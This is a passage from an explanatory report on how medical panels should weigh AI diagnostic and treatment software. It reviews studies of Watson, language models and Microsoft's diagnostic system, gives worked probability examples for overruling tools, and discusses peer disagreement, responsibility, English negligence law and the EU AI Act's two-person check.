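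Seeing the software's advice may itself lead doctors to agree with it. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* tested this with individual oncologists. Those who didn't specialise in breast cancer chose a treatment that Watson rated acceptable in 75.5% of cases before seeing its advice and 95.3% after. The rate for breast cancer specialists hardly changed, from 89.7% to 88.5%. The non-specialists may have learned something useful, but their agreement would also have risen if they had simply deferred to Watson.

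In two studies of bowel cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's recommendation lived longer, but this doesn't establish that the recommendations improved survival. Wu and colleagues point out that in one of the studies, advanced cancer was linked to both lower agreement with Watson and shorter survival. Patients whose treatment matched may therefore have lived longer because their cancer was less advanced.

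### What a blinded comparison would look like

Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) came closer to a fair test in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, a study at a hospital in Bangkok. They compared Watson's recommendations with treatments the hospital's doctors had chosen without seeing those recommendations. Where the two differed, a panel of oncologists judged both treatments without knowing which came from Watson.

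| Result | Number of 313 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same treatment, not reviewed | 166 |
| Both equally acceptable | 21 |
| Doctors' treatment better | 61 |
| Watson's treatment better | 37 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Watson and the doctors agreed 53% of the time. If agreement had been the only measure, all 147 differences would have counted as Watson's errors, but the panel found Watson's treatment better or equally acceptable in 58 of them. The doctors still did better overall, but the panel worked at the same hospital and counted a treatment as acceptable if it complied with the hospital's own practices. Nobody reviewed the cases where Watson and the doctors chose the same treatment, so any mistakes they shared were not counted.

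A better study would give the same complete files to the software and to two boards at different hospitals, none of which would see the others' answers. Outside experts would rate every recommendation, including identical ones, in a standard format that hid its source, and would rate how serious each error was. Using two boards would show how often competent boards differ. BEACON, a study now recruiting, has some of these features. According to TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, it will compare five language models with two independent boards for each of five groups of cancers. But its 100 cases are synthetic and standardised, so they may not include the kinds of gaps in real files that caused software errors in the lung cancer study.

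Such a study could show whose recommendations experts prefer, but not whether boards decide better with the software. To test that, researchers could have boards record a first decision on each case, then randomly assign the case to a second look with or without the software's advice. Blinded experts would rate the final plans, and researchers would follow the patients.

Any effect of the software on survival would be hard to detect. If its advice changed 13.6% of plans, as in Bengaluru, and raised two-year survival among the patients affected from 70% to 80%, survival across all patients would rise by only 1.4 percentage points. A trial would need more than 15,000 patients in each group to detect this reliably. It would need far fewer if it included only patients for whom the software's advice differed from the board's first decision.

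## Does a panel still help when the software is more accurate than its members?

Even if a program diagnoses better than any of a hospital's doctors, having several of them review each case can help if their mistakes differ from the program's. But a very accurate program makes few mistakes for them to correct, and a panel that overrules it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Pooling doctors with language models

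Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, the platform that also supplied Barnett's and Kurvers's data. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case, and pooled the lists by computer. The doctors never saw the models' answers or discussed the cases.

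As in the earlier studies, the first diagnosis on a list earned one point, the second earned half a point, and so on. Zöller and colleagues also multiplied each list's points by a weight, which they learned from a fifth of the cases and tested on the rest. A correct answer raised a member's weight by the fraction of the group that had got that case wrong, so members gained most by being right when others were wrong. Each model had its own weight, but the doctors shared one because many of them had solved only a few cases.

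A less accurate doctor can change the result. In an invented example, a model with a weight of 1.5 lists pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism second, and a doctor with a weight of 1 lists only pulmonary embolism. A second-place diagnosis gets half the weight, so pneumonia gets 1.5 points and pulmonary embolism gets 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, which makes the doctor's diagnosis the pair's first choice.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the models' pooled answers beat 85% of the physicians on the cases those physicians had solved. Even so, adding one physician improved every model and the pool of all five. Adding either of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

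The mixed groups did best because doctors and models missed different diagnoses. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. A single doctor had listed it in about a third of those cases, usually first. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer, so wrong diagnoses rarely collected enough points to win.

The models were better than most of the doctors, but groups of five doctors left the correct diagnosis off their pooled list in only 22% of cases, fewer than any model did. Newer models have since surpassed all five of these models, and a panel has less to add to a model that misses fewer diagnoses. Because of how the platform selects its cases, Zöller and colleagues think the gain they measured is probably an upper limit on what hospitals could expect.

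### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft has tested a newer diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on harder cases. It published the study in *Science* in October 2026 and announced the results in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22% when they could not. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

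*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The doctor or program started with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A language model with the full case file supplied the answers, and invented plausible results for tests the file didn't mention. The 21 physicians who took it were general practitioners and hospital generalists with a median of 12 years' experience. They averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%.

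Both the 2025 and 2026 studies tested physicians individually rather than in groups. In the 2025 study, physicians had to work without references, AI or colleagues. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a generalist would normally send such patients to a specialist, and they ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with a hospital's whole team. For the 2026 study, EconoTimes reports no results for physicians working with the AI.

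We can make a rough guess at what a group would have scored from Kurvers's study, where pooling ten diagnosticians' answers raised accuracy by 30 percentage points. The same gain would take Microsoft's physicians from 36% to 66% on the hard cases, still well below the AI's score, and from 47% to 77% on the emergency cases, close to the AI's score. The gain on the hard cases might well be smaller, because pooling fails when most doctors are drawn to the same wrong diagnosis, and journals tend to publish cases of that kind.

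The physicians' low scores also don't mean that the AI would improve care. The 2025 cases included no healthy patients, so the test could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and physicians will assess them independently. This study could show how often doctors catch what the system misses, which the published scores don't measure.

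Another study in *Science* this year did include real emergency patients. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that the emergency task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions while treating the patient. A panel would want a second opinion from software, but the result doesn't show whether the panel would use it well.

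### How much weight should the software get?

The earlier method of combining members' odds also works when the odds come from a judge's record of accuracy instead of stated confidence. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diagnoses, and the judges err independently. For a judge who is right with probability p, the best voting rule uses the logarithm of the odds as a weight,

ln(p / (1 − p))

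and chooses the answer with the larger total. A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of 0, as a coin would. A judge who is right 75% of the time gets ln 3 = 1.10, and a tool that is right 95% of the time gets ln 19 = 2.94.

Three such judges who agree have a combined weight of 3.30, just enough to overrule the tool. Two have only 2.20, which is too little even before subtracting the weight of a third who sides with the tool. The panel should therefore overrule the tool only when it is unanimous. In 1,000 cases, the tool is wrong on 50, and all three judges are right on 21 of those. The tool is right on the other 950, and all three judges are wrong on 15 of those. Overruling the tool in these 36 cases adds a net six correct decisions, which raises accuracy from 95% to about 95.6%.

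The table applies the same rule to tools of different accuracy. In every case, each judge is right 75% of the time and votes without seeing the tool's answer. When the tool is right 97% of the time, its weight is 3.48, and its answer should be followed even if the panel unanimously disagrees.

| Tool's accuracy alone | How often a unanimous panel is right when it disagrees with the tool | Accuracy if only a unanimous panel can overrule the tool |
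|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 87.2% |
| 90% | 75% | 92.8% |
| 95% | 59% | 95.6% |
| 97% | 46% | 96.8% |
| 99% | 21% | 97.9% |

The panel stops being useful once the software is about 96.4% accurate. Below that point, the benefit can still take a lot of work to obtain. With the 95% accurate tool, three professionals must each judge 1,000 cases to gain six correct decisions. If a simple majority of them could overrule the tool, accuracy would fall to 84.4%, the same as if the hospital had no tool.

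A hospital can apply the rule for the 95% tool without logarithms by giving the tool and the three judges one vote each and letting the tool break ties. Only a unanimous panel can then overrule the tool. But the hospital does need to know how accurate the tool is on its own patients. If it assumes 97% and the true figure is 90%, it will follow the tool over a unanimous panel, even though the panel would be right in three out of four of those disagreements.

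The result also depends heavily on how independent the judges are. Suppose their answers are identical on a random half of cases. All three are then wrong together on 13.3% of cases instead of 1.6%, and if they overrule the 95%-accurate tool whenever they are unanimous, accuracy falls to 85.3%. Colleagues with similar training who read the same file may be closer to this example than to the independent one. A panel that unanimously disagrees with a very accurate tool should therefore first consider whether its members have all made the same mistake.

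Whether a panel helps also depends on how often its members are right when the tool is wrong. If the judges are right on 75% of all cases but only 60% of those the tool gets wrong, letting a unanimous panel overrule the 95% accurate tool lowers accuracy to 94.7%. If they are still right on 75% overall but on 90% of the cases the tool gets wrong, it raises accuracy to 97.0%. Zöller's doctors improved on the models' results for a similar reason.

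### When there are many possible diagnoses

When there are two possible answers, the formula gives a negative weight to someone who is right 36% of the time, because that is worse than chance. That weight would be wrong for Microsoft's physicians, who were choosing among a very large number of diseases, where being right 36% of the time is far better than chance.

If there are k equally likely diagnoses and a judge's wrong answers are spread evenly over the others, the weight becomes ln(p(k − 1) / (1 − p)). With 20 possible diagnoses, a doctor who is right 36% of the time multiplies the odds of their diagnosis against any other by 0.36 × 19 / 0.64 = 10.7. A program that is right 83% of the time multiplies them by 92.8. Two such doctors who independently name the same disease multiply them by 10.7², or about 114, slightly more than the program does.

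Two doctors who agree with each other should therefore overrule the program, even if each doctor is usually wrong and the program is usually right, because two people who are guessing badly will rarely guess the same disease out of 20. However, the doctors would rarely agree on a diagnosis different from the program's, so overruling it whenever they do raises accuracy only from 83% to 83.4%.

Wrong answers can cluster on one common disease, as they do in wicked cases. A panel should therefore give more weight to agreement on an unusual diagnosis that few people would reach by mistake than to agreement on the diagnosis everyone thinks of first.

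### What the software doesn't know

So far the doctors and the software have had the same evidence. But doctors often know something about a patient that isn't in the file, and one such fact can matter more than several opinions.

Suppose a program gives a 97% probability that a breathless patient has pneumonia rather than a pulmonary embolism, which is odds of about 32 to 1. One of the doctors then learns that an ultrasound has just found a clot in the patient's leg. If this finding is 50 times as common in patients with an embolism as in patients with pneumonia, the odds become 50 to 32 in favour of an embolism, a probability of about 61%. The doctor who knows this should overrule the program, but without the ultrasound result even three doctors who agreed with each other should not. If the program's estimate already included the result, however, the doctor would be counting the same evidence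 twice.

A panel can still help when the software is more accurate than its members, but it does better by asking what they know than by counting their votes. Suppose a program is right on 970 of 1,000 cases. In 40 of the cases, one panel member knows a fact that is missing from the file and settles the diagnosis, and the program is right on only half of those 40. If the member always mentions the fact, the panel corrects 20 errors and accuracy rises to 99%. If the member mentions it 40% of the time, as in the earlier example of a hidden profile, accuracy rises only to 97.8%.

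In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl discussed when a fact is important enough to override a formula. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. Meehl worried that clinicians would see such exceptions where there were none. In the example of the 1,000 cases, about 20 mistaken overrides among the other 960 would cancel the whole gain, so a panel helps only if it wrongly believes it has special knowledge in fewer than about 2% of ordinary cases.

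Software can also ask for missing facts. In one of Nori's cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning the patient, ordered tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. Microsoft's system asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The simulated patient answered honestly, but a real one might admit drinking sanitizer only to a trusted nurse, or a nurse might find the bottle.

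Some of what doctors know is about the patient's wishes. The lung cancer patient's weariness with tests gave the board a good reason to choose a different treatment, though it did not make the model's assessment of the disease wrong. Weighting opinions by their accuracy cannot settle that kind of disagreement.

### Do people and software do better together in practice?

The formulas show what a panel could gain, but in experiments people have often added less than that or made results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. Combinations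 also lost more on decisions than on tasks such as writing. Much of the software tested is now out of date, but as software improves, the AI is more often the more accurate one, which is the case where adding people tended to make results worse.

People find it hard to improve on an accurate tool partly because it makes so few errors for them to correct. If a tool choosing between two answers is right 95% of the time, it gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. A person who sometimes overrules it therefore improves on it only if they are more than 19 times as likely to do so when it is wrong as when it is right. The medical trainees in He's study were about three times as likely to override the AI when it was wrong, but they needed a ratio of more than five because the AI was right on five scans for every one it got wrong. Pooling three trainees' answers recovered almost all the accuracy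 they had lost individually, but it did not improve on simply following the AI.

A later trial with qualified doctors found a smaller loss. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians diagnosed cases using either ordinary reference sources or a language model that pointed out where its assessment differed from theirs. Clinicians with ordinary sources averaged 75%, while those with the model averaged 85% or 82%, depending on how the researchers organised the exchange. The model alone scored 90%, though its lead over the clinicians who used it could have been due to chance. Using the model clearly helped the doctors, but the trial gives no evidence that their involvement improved on the model's own accuracy.

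The quiz teams studied by Gor and colleagues are the best counterexample, since the teams and their AI advisers did much better together than either the teams or the advisers did alone. But each team could choose between two advisers and could often check an answer against the clues in the question. Screening panels had less information for checking the software's flags, and Warren's pairs dismissed most of the software's correct early warnings.

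A panel can improve on software that is more accurate than its members, but there is little evidence that professional panels do so in ordinary work. Zöller's result is the most encouraging for medicine, but a computer combined the answers by a fixed rule, so no doctor had the chance to reject a model's correct diagnosis.

### Can several AI systems replace colleagues?

If the main value of colleagues is a second opinion, a hospital could get that more cheaply from another program. Microsoft's system already imitates a panel. In the 2025 version, one language model played five roles: keeping a ranked list of diagnoses, arguing against the leading diagnosis, choosing tests, watching costs and checking for mistakes. The 2026 version also uses a simulated panel of clinical experts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026).

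Simulating a panel seems to help. Nori and colleagues found that the five roles raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from different companies. The gain was much smaller for o3, the most accurate model, which rose from 78.6% alone to 81.9%, and that difference could be due to chance. Running several simulated panels and having another panel choose among their answers raised accuracy to 85.5%. In cases where the panel and o3 alone disagreed, the researchers found that the panel had more often looked for evidence against its first idea. A role that argues against the leading diagnosis can correct a hasty conclusion, but it can't add medical knowledge that the model playing all five roles lacks.

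Using models from different companies might supply it. Zöller's five pooled models included the correct diagnosis in a list of five more often than any single model did, but they ranked it first only about as often as the best model. A second model therefore seems more useful for suggesting what a doctor may have overlooked than for choosing the final answer.

Models also share more errors with one another than with people. Zöller and colleagues found that two models were more likely to rank the same diagnosis first than a model and a doctor were, and that the difference was especially large when both were wrong. This fits the results of Kohli and Spiro, who found that a panel of language models was equivalent to a much smaller number of independent judges. The models in all three studies are old. Newer ones might make more varied errors, or more similar ones if companies increasingly train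 on the same material.

Some evidence suggests that newer models still share weaknesses. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 standardised cases. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the diseases a doctor should consider before the diagnosis is clear. A colleague's different idea is most useful at that stage. However, the result doesn't show that the models left out the same diseases, and they could still complement one another if they left out different ones.

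A person who consults several programs must also decide how to interpret their agreement. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Yuta Tsuchiya and Yukino Baba studied this with 348 people recruited online, who predicted strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. Participants made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and made a final prediction. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that work through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each was right on exactly 70% of the test cases. A language model wrote explanations of their predictions.

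Accuracy stopped improving beyond three advisers, as in the income results described earlier. When the advisers all or nearly all agreed, people tended to over-rely on them. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, much as one person giving the correct answer did in Asch's line experiments. When the advisers were widely split, people became confused and were worse at judging when to rely on them. Giving the advisers a more human style made them seem more useful on some tasks but did not, on average, make people conform more.

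Following a unanimous panel of programs can be reasonable. If three advisers who are each right 70% of the time err independently, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree. If they are copies of one another, they always agree and are right only 70% of the time. The three matching answers look the same in both cases, so the person reading them needs a record of the advisers' past errors to tell which case applies. When three independent advisers split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single adviser. One dissent among independent advisers should therefore reduce a person's confidence considerably, even though the dissenter is more likely to be wrong than the majority.

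The experiment provides little evidence about software that far outperforms its users, because the researchers chose tasks on which people alone would be right 60% to 70% of the time, close to the advisers' accuracy. The participants also worked alone. A panel of doctors consulting several programs would have to interpret both the agreement among its members and the agreement among the programs, and nobody seems to have tested how well professionals do this.

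## What should a panel conclude from disagreement with a tool, and who is responsible?

When a panel and its software disagree, the panel has to decide how far to change its mind. It also has to act, and if the patient comes to harm, someone has to answer for the decision. Philosophers have studied the first problem under the name of peer disagreement, mostly in cases involving two people.

### Disagreement between peers

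Two people are peers on a question if they are equally likely to answer it correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of Janice and Danny, two students who often get different answers to maths problems. They know that in those cases each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong 20% of the time. Danny solves a new problem and then learns that Janice got a different answer.

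On the equal-weight view, Danny should now consider the two answers equally likely. On the steadfast view, he may stay confident because he has worked through the problem and can see why his answer follows. Its defenders add that someone who has read the evidence correctly should not have to become as doubtful as someone who has misread it. But a mistaken person's reasoning usually seems sound to them too, so the equal-weight view seems the better guide for a panel whose members have not yet compared their reasons.

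A panel can give two opinions equal weight without averaging them. If a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and two doctors who are each right 75% of the time disagree about whether the patient has it, the probability stays at 50%. But if both say the patient has it and they judged independently, the probability rises to 90%. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* suggests combining a doctor's and a program's probabilities by adding them and rescaling, which amounts to an average. When the two doctors agree, that method would give 75%, which is correct only if the second opinion adds no new information.

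Philosophers on both sides of the debate accept that the number of people who agree means little unless their opinions are independent. *Belief dependence* (2019) argues that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared opinion is worth no more than one person's.

Doctors sometimes treat software roughly as the equal-weight view recommends. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners descriptions of invented patients and advice from a real cancer risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave the calculator's estimate the same weight as their own. Whether they were right depends on whether the calculator was as likely to be correct as they were.

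### Can a tool be a peer?

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a case imagined by the philosopher Thomas Grote and the data scientist Philipp Berens, in which a dermatologist and a program reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. Deferring to the program looks reasonable because it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But the dermatologist can't examine how the program reached its answer, and so can't easily tell how much weight to give it.

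In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) argue that a tool cannot be a peer. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need another test, but a program does not respond to a doctor's reasons. If the doctor adjusts its settings until the output looks sensible, the program no longer provides a check. Some methods show which features of a scan influenced the output, but the doctor has to interpret those features using the assumptions in dispute. They conclude that a program's accuracy can decide a disagreement in its favour but can't resolve it.

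Some of this is out of date because language models can generate reasons for an answer and replies to objections, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

A more basic reply is that a record of accuracy may be enough reason to change one's mind. Danny knew nothing about Janice's reasoning, only how often she had been right. Doctors also change their minds because of blood tests, which come with no reasoning. In Kempt and Nagel's own analogy, a colleague with an excellent record gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They say the doctor in charge may not simply adopt this diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. But the doctor should still be less confident than before. Their argument is more convincing about who can take responsibility for a decision than about what to believe.

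To judge how seriously to take a disagreement with a tool, a panel needs a record of who was right in past disagreements. Overall accuracy figures aren't enough. Suppose a doctor is right on 750 of 1,000 cases and a tool is right on 800. If they err independently, they disagree on 350 cases, and the tool is right on 200 of those, or 57%. If they have the same overall accuracy but make mostly the same errors and disagree on only 70 cases, the tool is right on 60 of those, or 86%.

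A record of accuracy is also little help in resolving disagreements over what to do. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a program that recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The doctor recommends monitoring without treatment. The two recommendations may rest on the same diagnosis but different judgments about whether another clot or a serious bleed is the greater danger.

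### What a colleague's agreement is worth

A panel can also ask a colleague about the tool's finding. How much the answer should change the panel's mind depends on whether the colleague had already seen the tool's report.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not. A tool that is right 80% of the time reports the disease, so the odds that the patient has it are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A colleague who is right 75% of the time, odds of 3 to 1, then examines the patient without seeing the tool's result. If the colleague also finds the disease, the odds become 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, or 92%. If the colleague finds no disease, they become 4 / 3 = 1.33 to 1, or 57%.

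If the colleague saw the report and follows it half the time, like the judges in the earlier example of a shared tool, the colleague will agree with 87.5% of correct reports and 62.5% of wrong ones. Agreement is then only 1.4 times as likely when the disease is present, and it raises the odds to 5.6 to 1, a probability of 85%.

Disagreement still lowers the probability to 57%. A colleague never contradicts the tool while following it, so any contradiction must come from the colleague's own judgement. The table also includes two extremes, a colleague who always follows the tool and one who distrusts software and rejects half of its findings without looking.

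| Colleague | Probability of disease if the colleague agrees | Probability of disease if the colleague disagrees | How often the colleague disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the report | 92% | 57% | 35% |
| Follows the report half the time | 85% | 57% | 17.5% |
| Always follows the report | 80% | Never happens | 0% |
| Rejects the report half the time | 92% | 74% | 67.5% |

A panel should therefore take dissent from a colleague who has seen the report as seriously as dissent from one who hasn't, but should discount that colleague's agreement. If three such colleagues all agree, and each decides separately whether to follow the tool, together they multiply the odds by only 1.4³ = 2.7, which is less than one independent colleague does. If a colleague distrusts software, the panel should instead take their agreement seriously and discount their dissent.

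Seeing the tool's report does not reduce the value of each dissent, but it makes dissent rarer. In 1,000 reports of the disease, the tool is wrong 200 times. The independent colleague objects to 150 of these wrong reports, and the colleague who follows half the reports objects to 75.

The calculation assumes that the colleague follows the tool at random. People may instead follow it mainly when they are unsure, which would make their dissent stronger evidence that the tool is wrong. If the colleague follows half of the tool's correct reports but only a quarter of its wrong ones, dissent lowers the probability of disease to 47%.

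Whether these differences matter depends on the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor can suspend judgement about which treatment is best but not action, because continuing to deliberate means not operating for now. If a further scan is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease is above 20%, the panel should order one whatever the colleague thinks. If a risky operation is justified only above 90%, agreement from an independent colleague is enough to justify it, but agreement from the colleague who half follows the tool is not.

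### Calling in another doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second doctor must give an opinion if a program's diagnosis contradicts that of the doctor in charge. If the program agrees, no second opinion is needed, which saves the hospital the cost of another doctor. When a second doctor is consulted, the two doctors can exchange reasons and answer for the result.

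In the survey *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, 86 of 162 physicians (53%) said they would want a third opinion if a doctor and an equally accurate AI disagreed. If the AI was more accurate than doctors, 108 of 160 (68%) said they would want one. Even then, more of the remaining physicians sided with the doctor (29) than with the AI (18).

The rule depends on the first doctor reaching a diagnosis before seeing the program's. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge that doctors may be tempted to look at the program's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. The next table shows how much worse the results would be in 1,000 cases if they did, assuming the same accuracies as before. The second doctor is also right 75% of the time, judges independently and decides the disputed cases.

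| | First doctor judges before seeing the tool's answer | First doctor sees the answer and follows it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to the second doctor | 350 | 175 |
| Errors on which the first doctor and the tool agree | 50 | 125 |
| Correct final decisions | 863 | 831 |

A hospital that counted only the second doctor's workload would prefer the arrangement in the last column, although it makes more mistakes.

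An obvious objection is that the rule takes extra time, even when doctors apply it properly. In this example, more than a third of cases need a second doctor. In Warren's breast-screening study, arbitrations rose by half when software replaced a human reader. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the software's speed, and they would not apply it where no doctor is available. Pozzi and colleagues add that waiting for a second opinion can harm a patient with a clot in the lung, and that the second doctor might recommend yet another treatment.

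Jongsma and Sand (2022) raise a different objection in *Agree to disagree*. They argue that agreement between a doctor and a program needs as much justification as disagreement, because the two can agree for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues discuss this as "false confirmation", in which the program makes a mistaken doctor more confident. On Jongsma and Sand's argument, if disagreement requires another doctor, so does agreement, and the software saves no time. They consider this a reason to reject the rule.

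The arithmetic supports their worry about shared errors, but not the conclusion that agreement and disagreement need equal scrutiny. When the first doctor judges independently, 50 of the 650 cases on which doctor and tool agree are wrong, or about 8%. If the tool alone decided the 350 disputed cases, it would be wrong on 150, or 43%. A second doctor who reviewed all 650 agreed cases would object to about 38 of the 50 errors and to 150 of the 600 correct decisions. If the majority decided, the first doctor and the tool would outvote the second doctor every time. Reviewing agreed cases is therefore useful only if a single objection can reopen them, and here about four in five objections would be mistaken.

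Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for disagreements. They think the doctor should consider the source of the disagreement, and perhaps repeat a test, gather more evidence or choose a treatment between the two proposals, such as a short course of blood thinners. This approach suits disagreements about treatment better than a fixed rule does. But a compromise can be worse than either proposal, and a doctor who is free to choose a response can also ignore the disagreement. When there is time for another opinion on a diagnosis, Kempt and Nagel's rule seems the safer default.

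### How responsibility thins out

A second doctor can take responsibility as well as correct mistakes. Some patients interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* thought only a human could give a real second opinion. One compared an AI's advice to heart monitor readings.

Adding people can also leave each of them feeling less responsible. The flight-simulator experiment suggests that two people who are both responsible for checking may not check any better than one. A radiologist may accept a mark because the software is usually right, a colleague may confirm the finding because the radiologist and the software agree, and a surgeon may operate because the report looks settled. Afterwards, the hospital can say that doctors made the decision, and the manufacturer that its instructions told users to check.

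Professionals consult each other partly to share responsibility. In *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty*, a general practitioner described a conversation with a colleague as "sharing the risk with another clinician". Others saw a colleague's support as a defence if a patient sued. But a colleague's signature adds little protection for the patient if that colleague merely went along with the software.

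Responsibility doesn't have to shrink as more people share it. Each doctor on a panel can be responsible for how carefully they examined the case and for what they told the others, so three careless doctors would each be fully to blame for their carelessness. This view is more plausible than holding doctors responsible only for outcomes that their own vote changed. If three doctors voted unanimously for a harmful operation, none of them could have prevented it by voting differently, so nobody would be responsible for the mistake.

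Writers on medical AI disagree about who is responsible for the outcome. According to the review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, most think physicians remain responsible even when they delegate tasks to software. Kempt and Nagel agree, because otherwise nobody might be responsible for a misdiagnosis. They also discuss the opposing argument that a doctor who follows a certified, highly accurate program is less to blame if it is wrong. On this view, society already accepts drugs whose effects nobody fully understands, and could compensate victims of software errors under agreed rules. Jongsma and Sand focus more on duties that come before any error, such as training doctors to notice when a program's accuracy declines.

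Holding only the doctor responsible is simple, but it is unfair if the hospital chose the tool and the doctor could not check it. A doctor can reasonably be held responsible for ignoring visible evidence in the scan that contradicts the tool. The hospital and the manufacturer are better placed to answer for a tool that performs badly on a whole group of patients.

### Negligence law

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, and for disregarding the recommendation if they reject a correct one. The review cites a September 2026 article in which Daniel Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

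In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) analyses how English law might treat such cases. A wrong decision is not negligent in itself. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper. The *Bolitho* case of 1997 added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A colleague's agreement may help to show that a decision was reasonable, but it isn't conclusive.

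Berz argues that a doctor should not be obliged to follow a program just because it is more accurate than the average doctor, since it may not be more accurate than that particular doctor on a particular patient. A doctor should have to justify rejecting the program's advice only if regulators have approved the program, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Following an endorsed program would normally be reasonable, but not when its output plainly contradicts other evidence about the patient.

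These conditions would protect doctors from blame for distrusting a program they can't assess. They could also protect a doctor who harms a patient by rejecting an unexplained but very accurate program. Berz accepts this result because negligence law judges whether a person's decision was reasonable, and because good average results can hide poor results for minorities.

If a hospital failed to keep a program's output or the doctors' reasons for accepting it, a court might count the missing records against the hospital. In an English case that Berz discusses, an employer had failed to measure noise levels as the law required, and the court therefore viewed a worker's evidence about the noise more favourably. Where nobody can establish who caused an error, Berz suggests that compensation without proof of fault may work better than stretching the law of negligence.

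### When European law requires two people

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on camera footage with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so the exception could cover many of the cases in which a false match does most harm.

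The two-person requirement is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has amended the Act, with final Council approval on 29 June, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Joinble's *EU Digital Omnibus* reports a 16-month extension for the category that includes biometric identification, which moves the date to 2 December 2027. The Act's rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those rules require that a person can override the system, but Article 14(5) does not require the two-person check in medicine.

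Article 14(5) requires two people to check a match separately, but their checks may not be independent, because both know that the software has proposed it. Suppose they behave like the colleague who follows the tool half the time, and the software proposes 1,000 matches, 200 of them wrong. One checker would confirm 125 of the wrong matches, and two would both confirm 78. If the software didn't influence them, they would both confirm only about 13. The rule also doesn't catch cases where the software fails to recognise someone, because there is then no match to check.

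## How should deliberation be arranged when software gives a recommendation?

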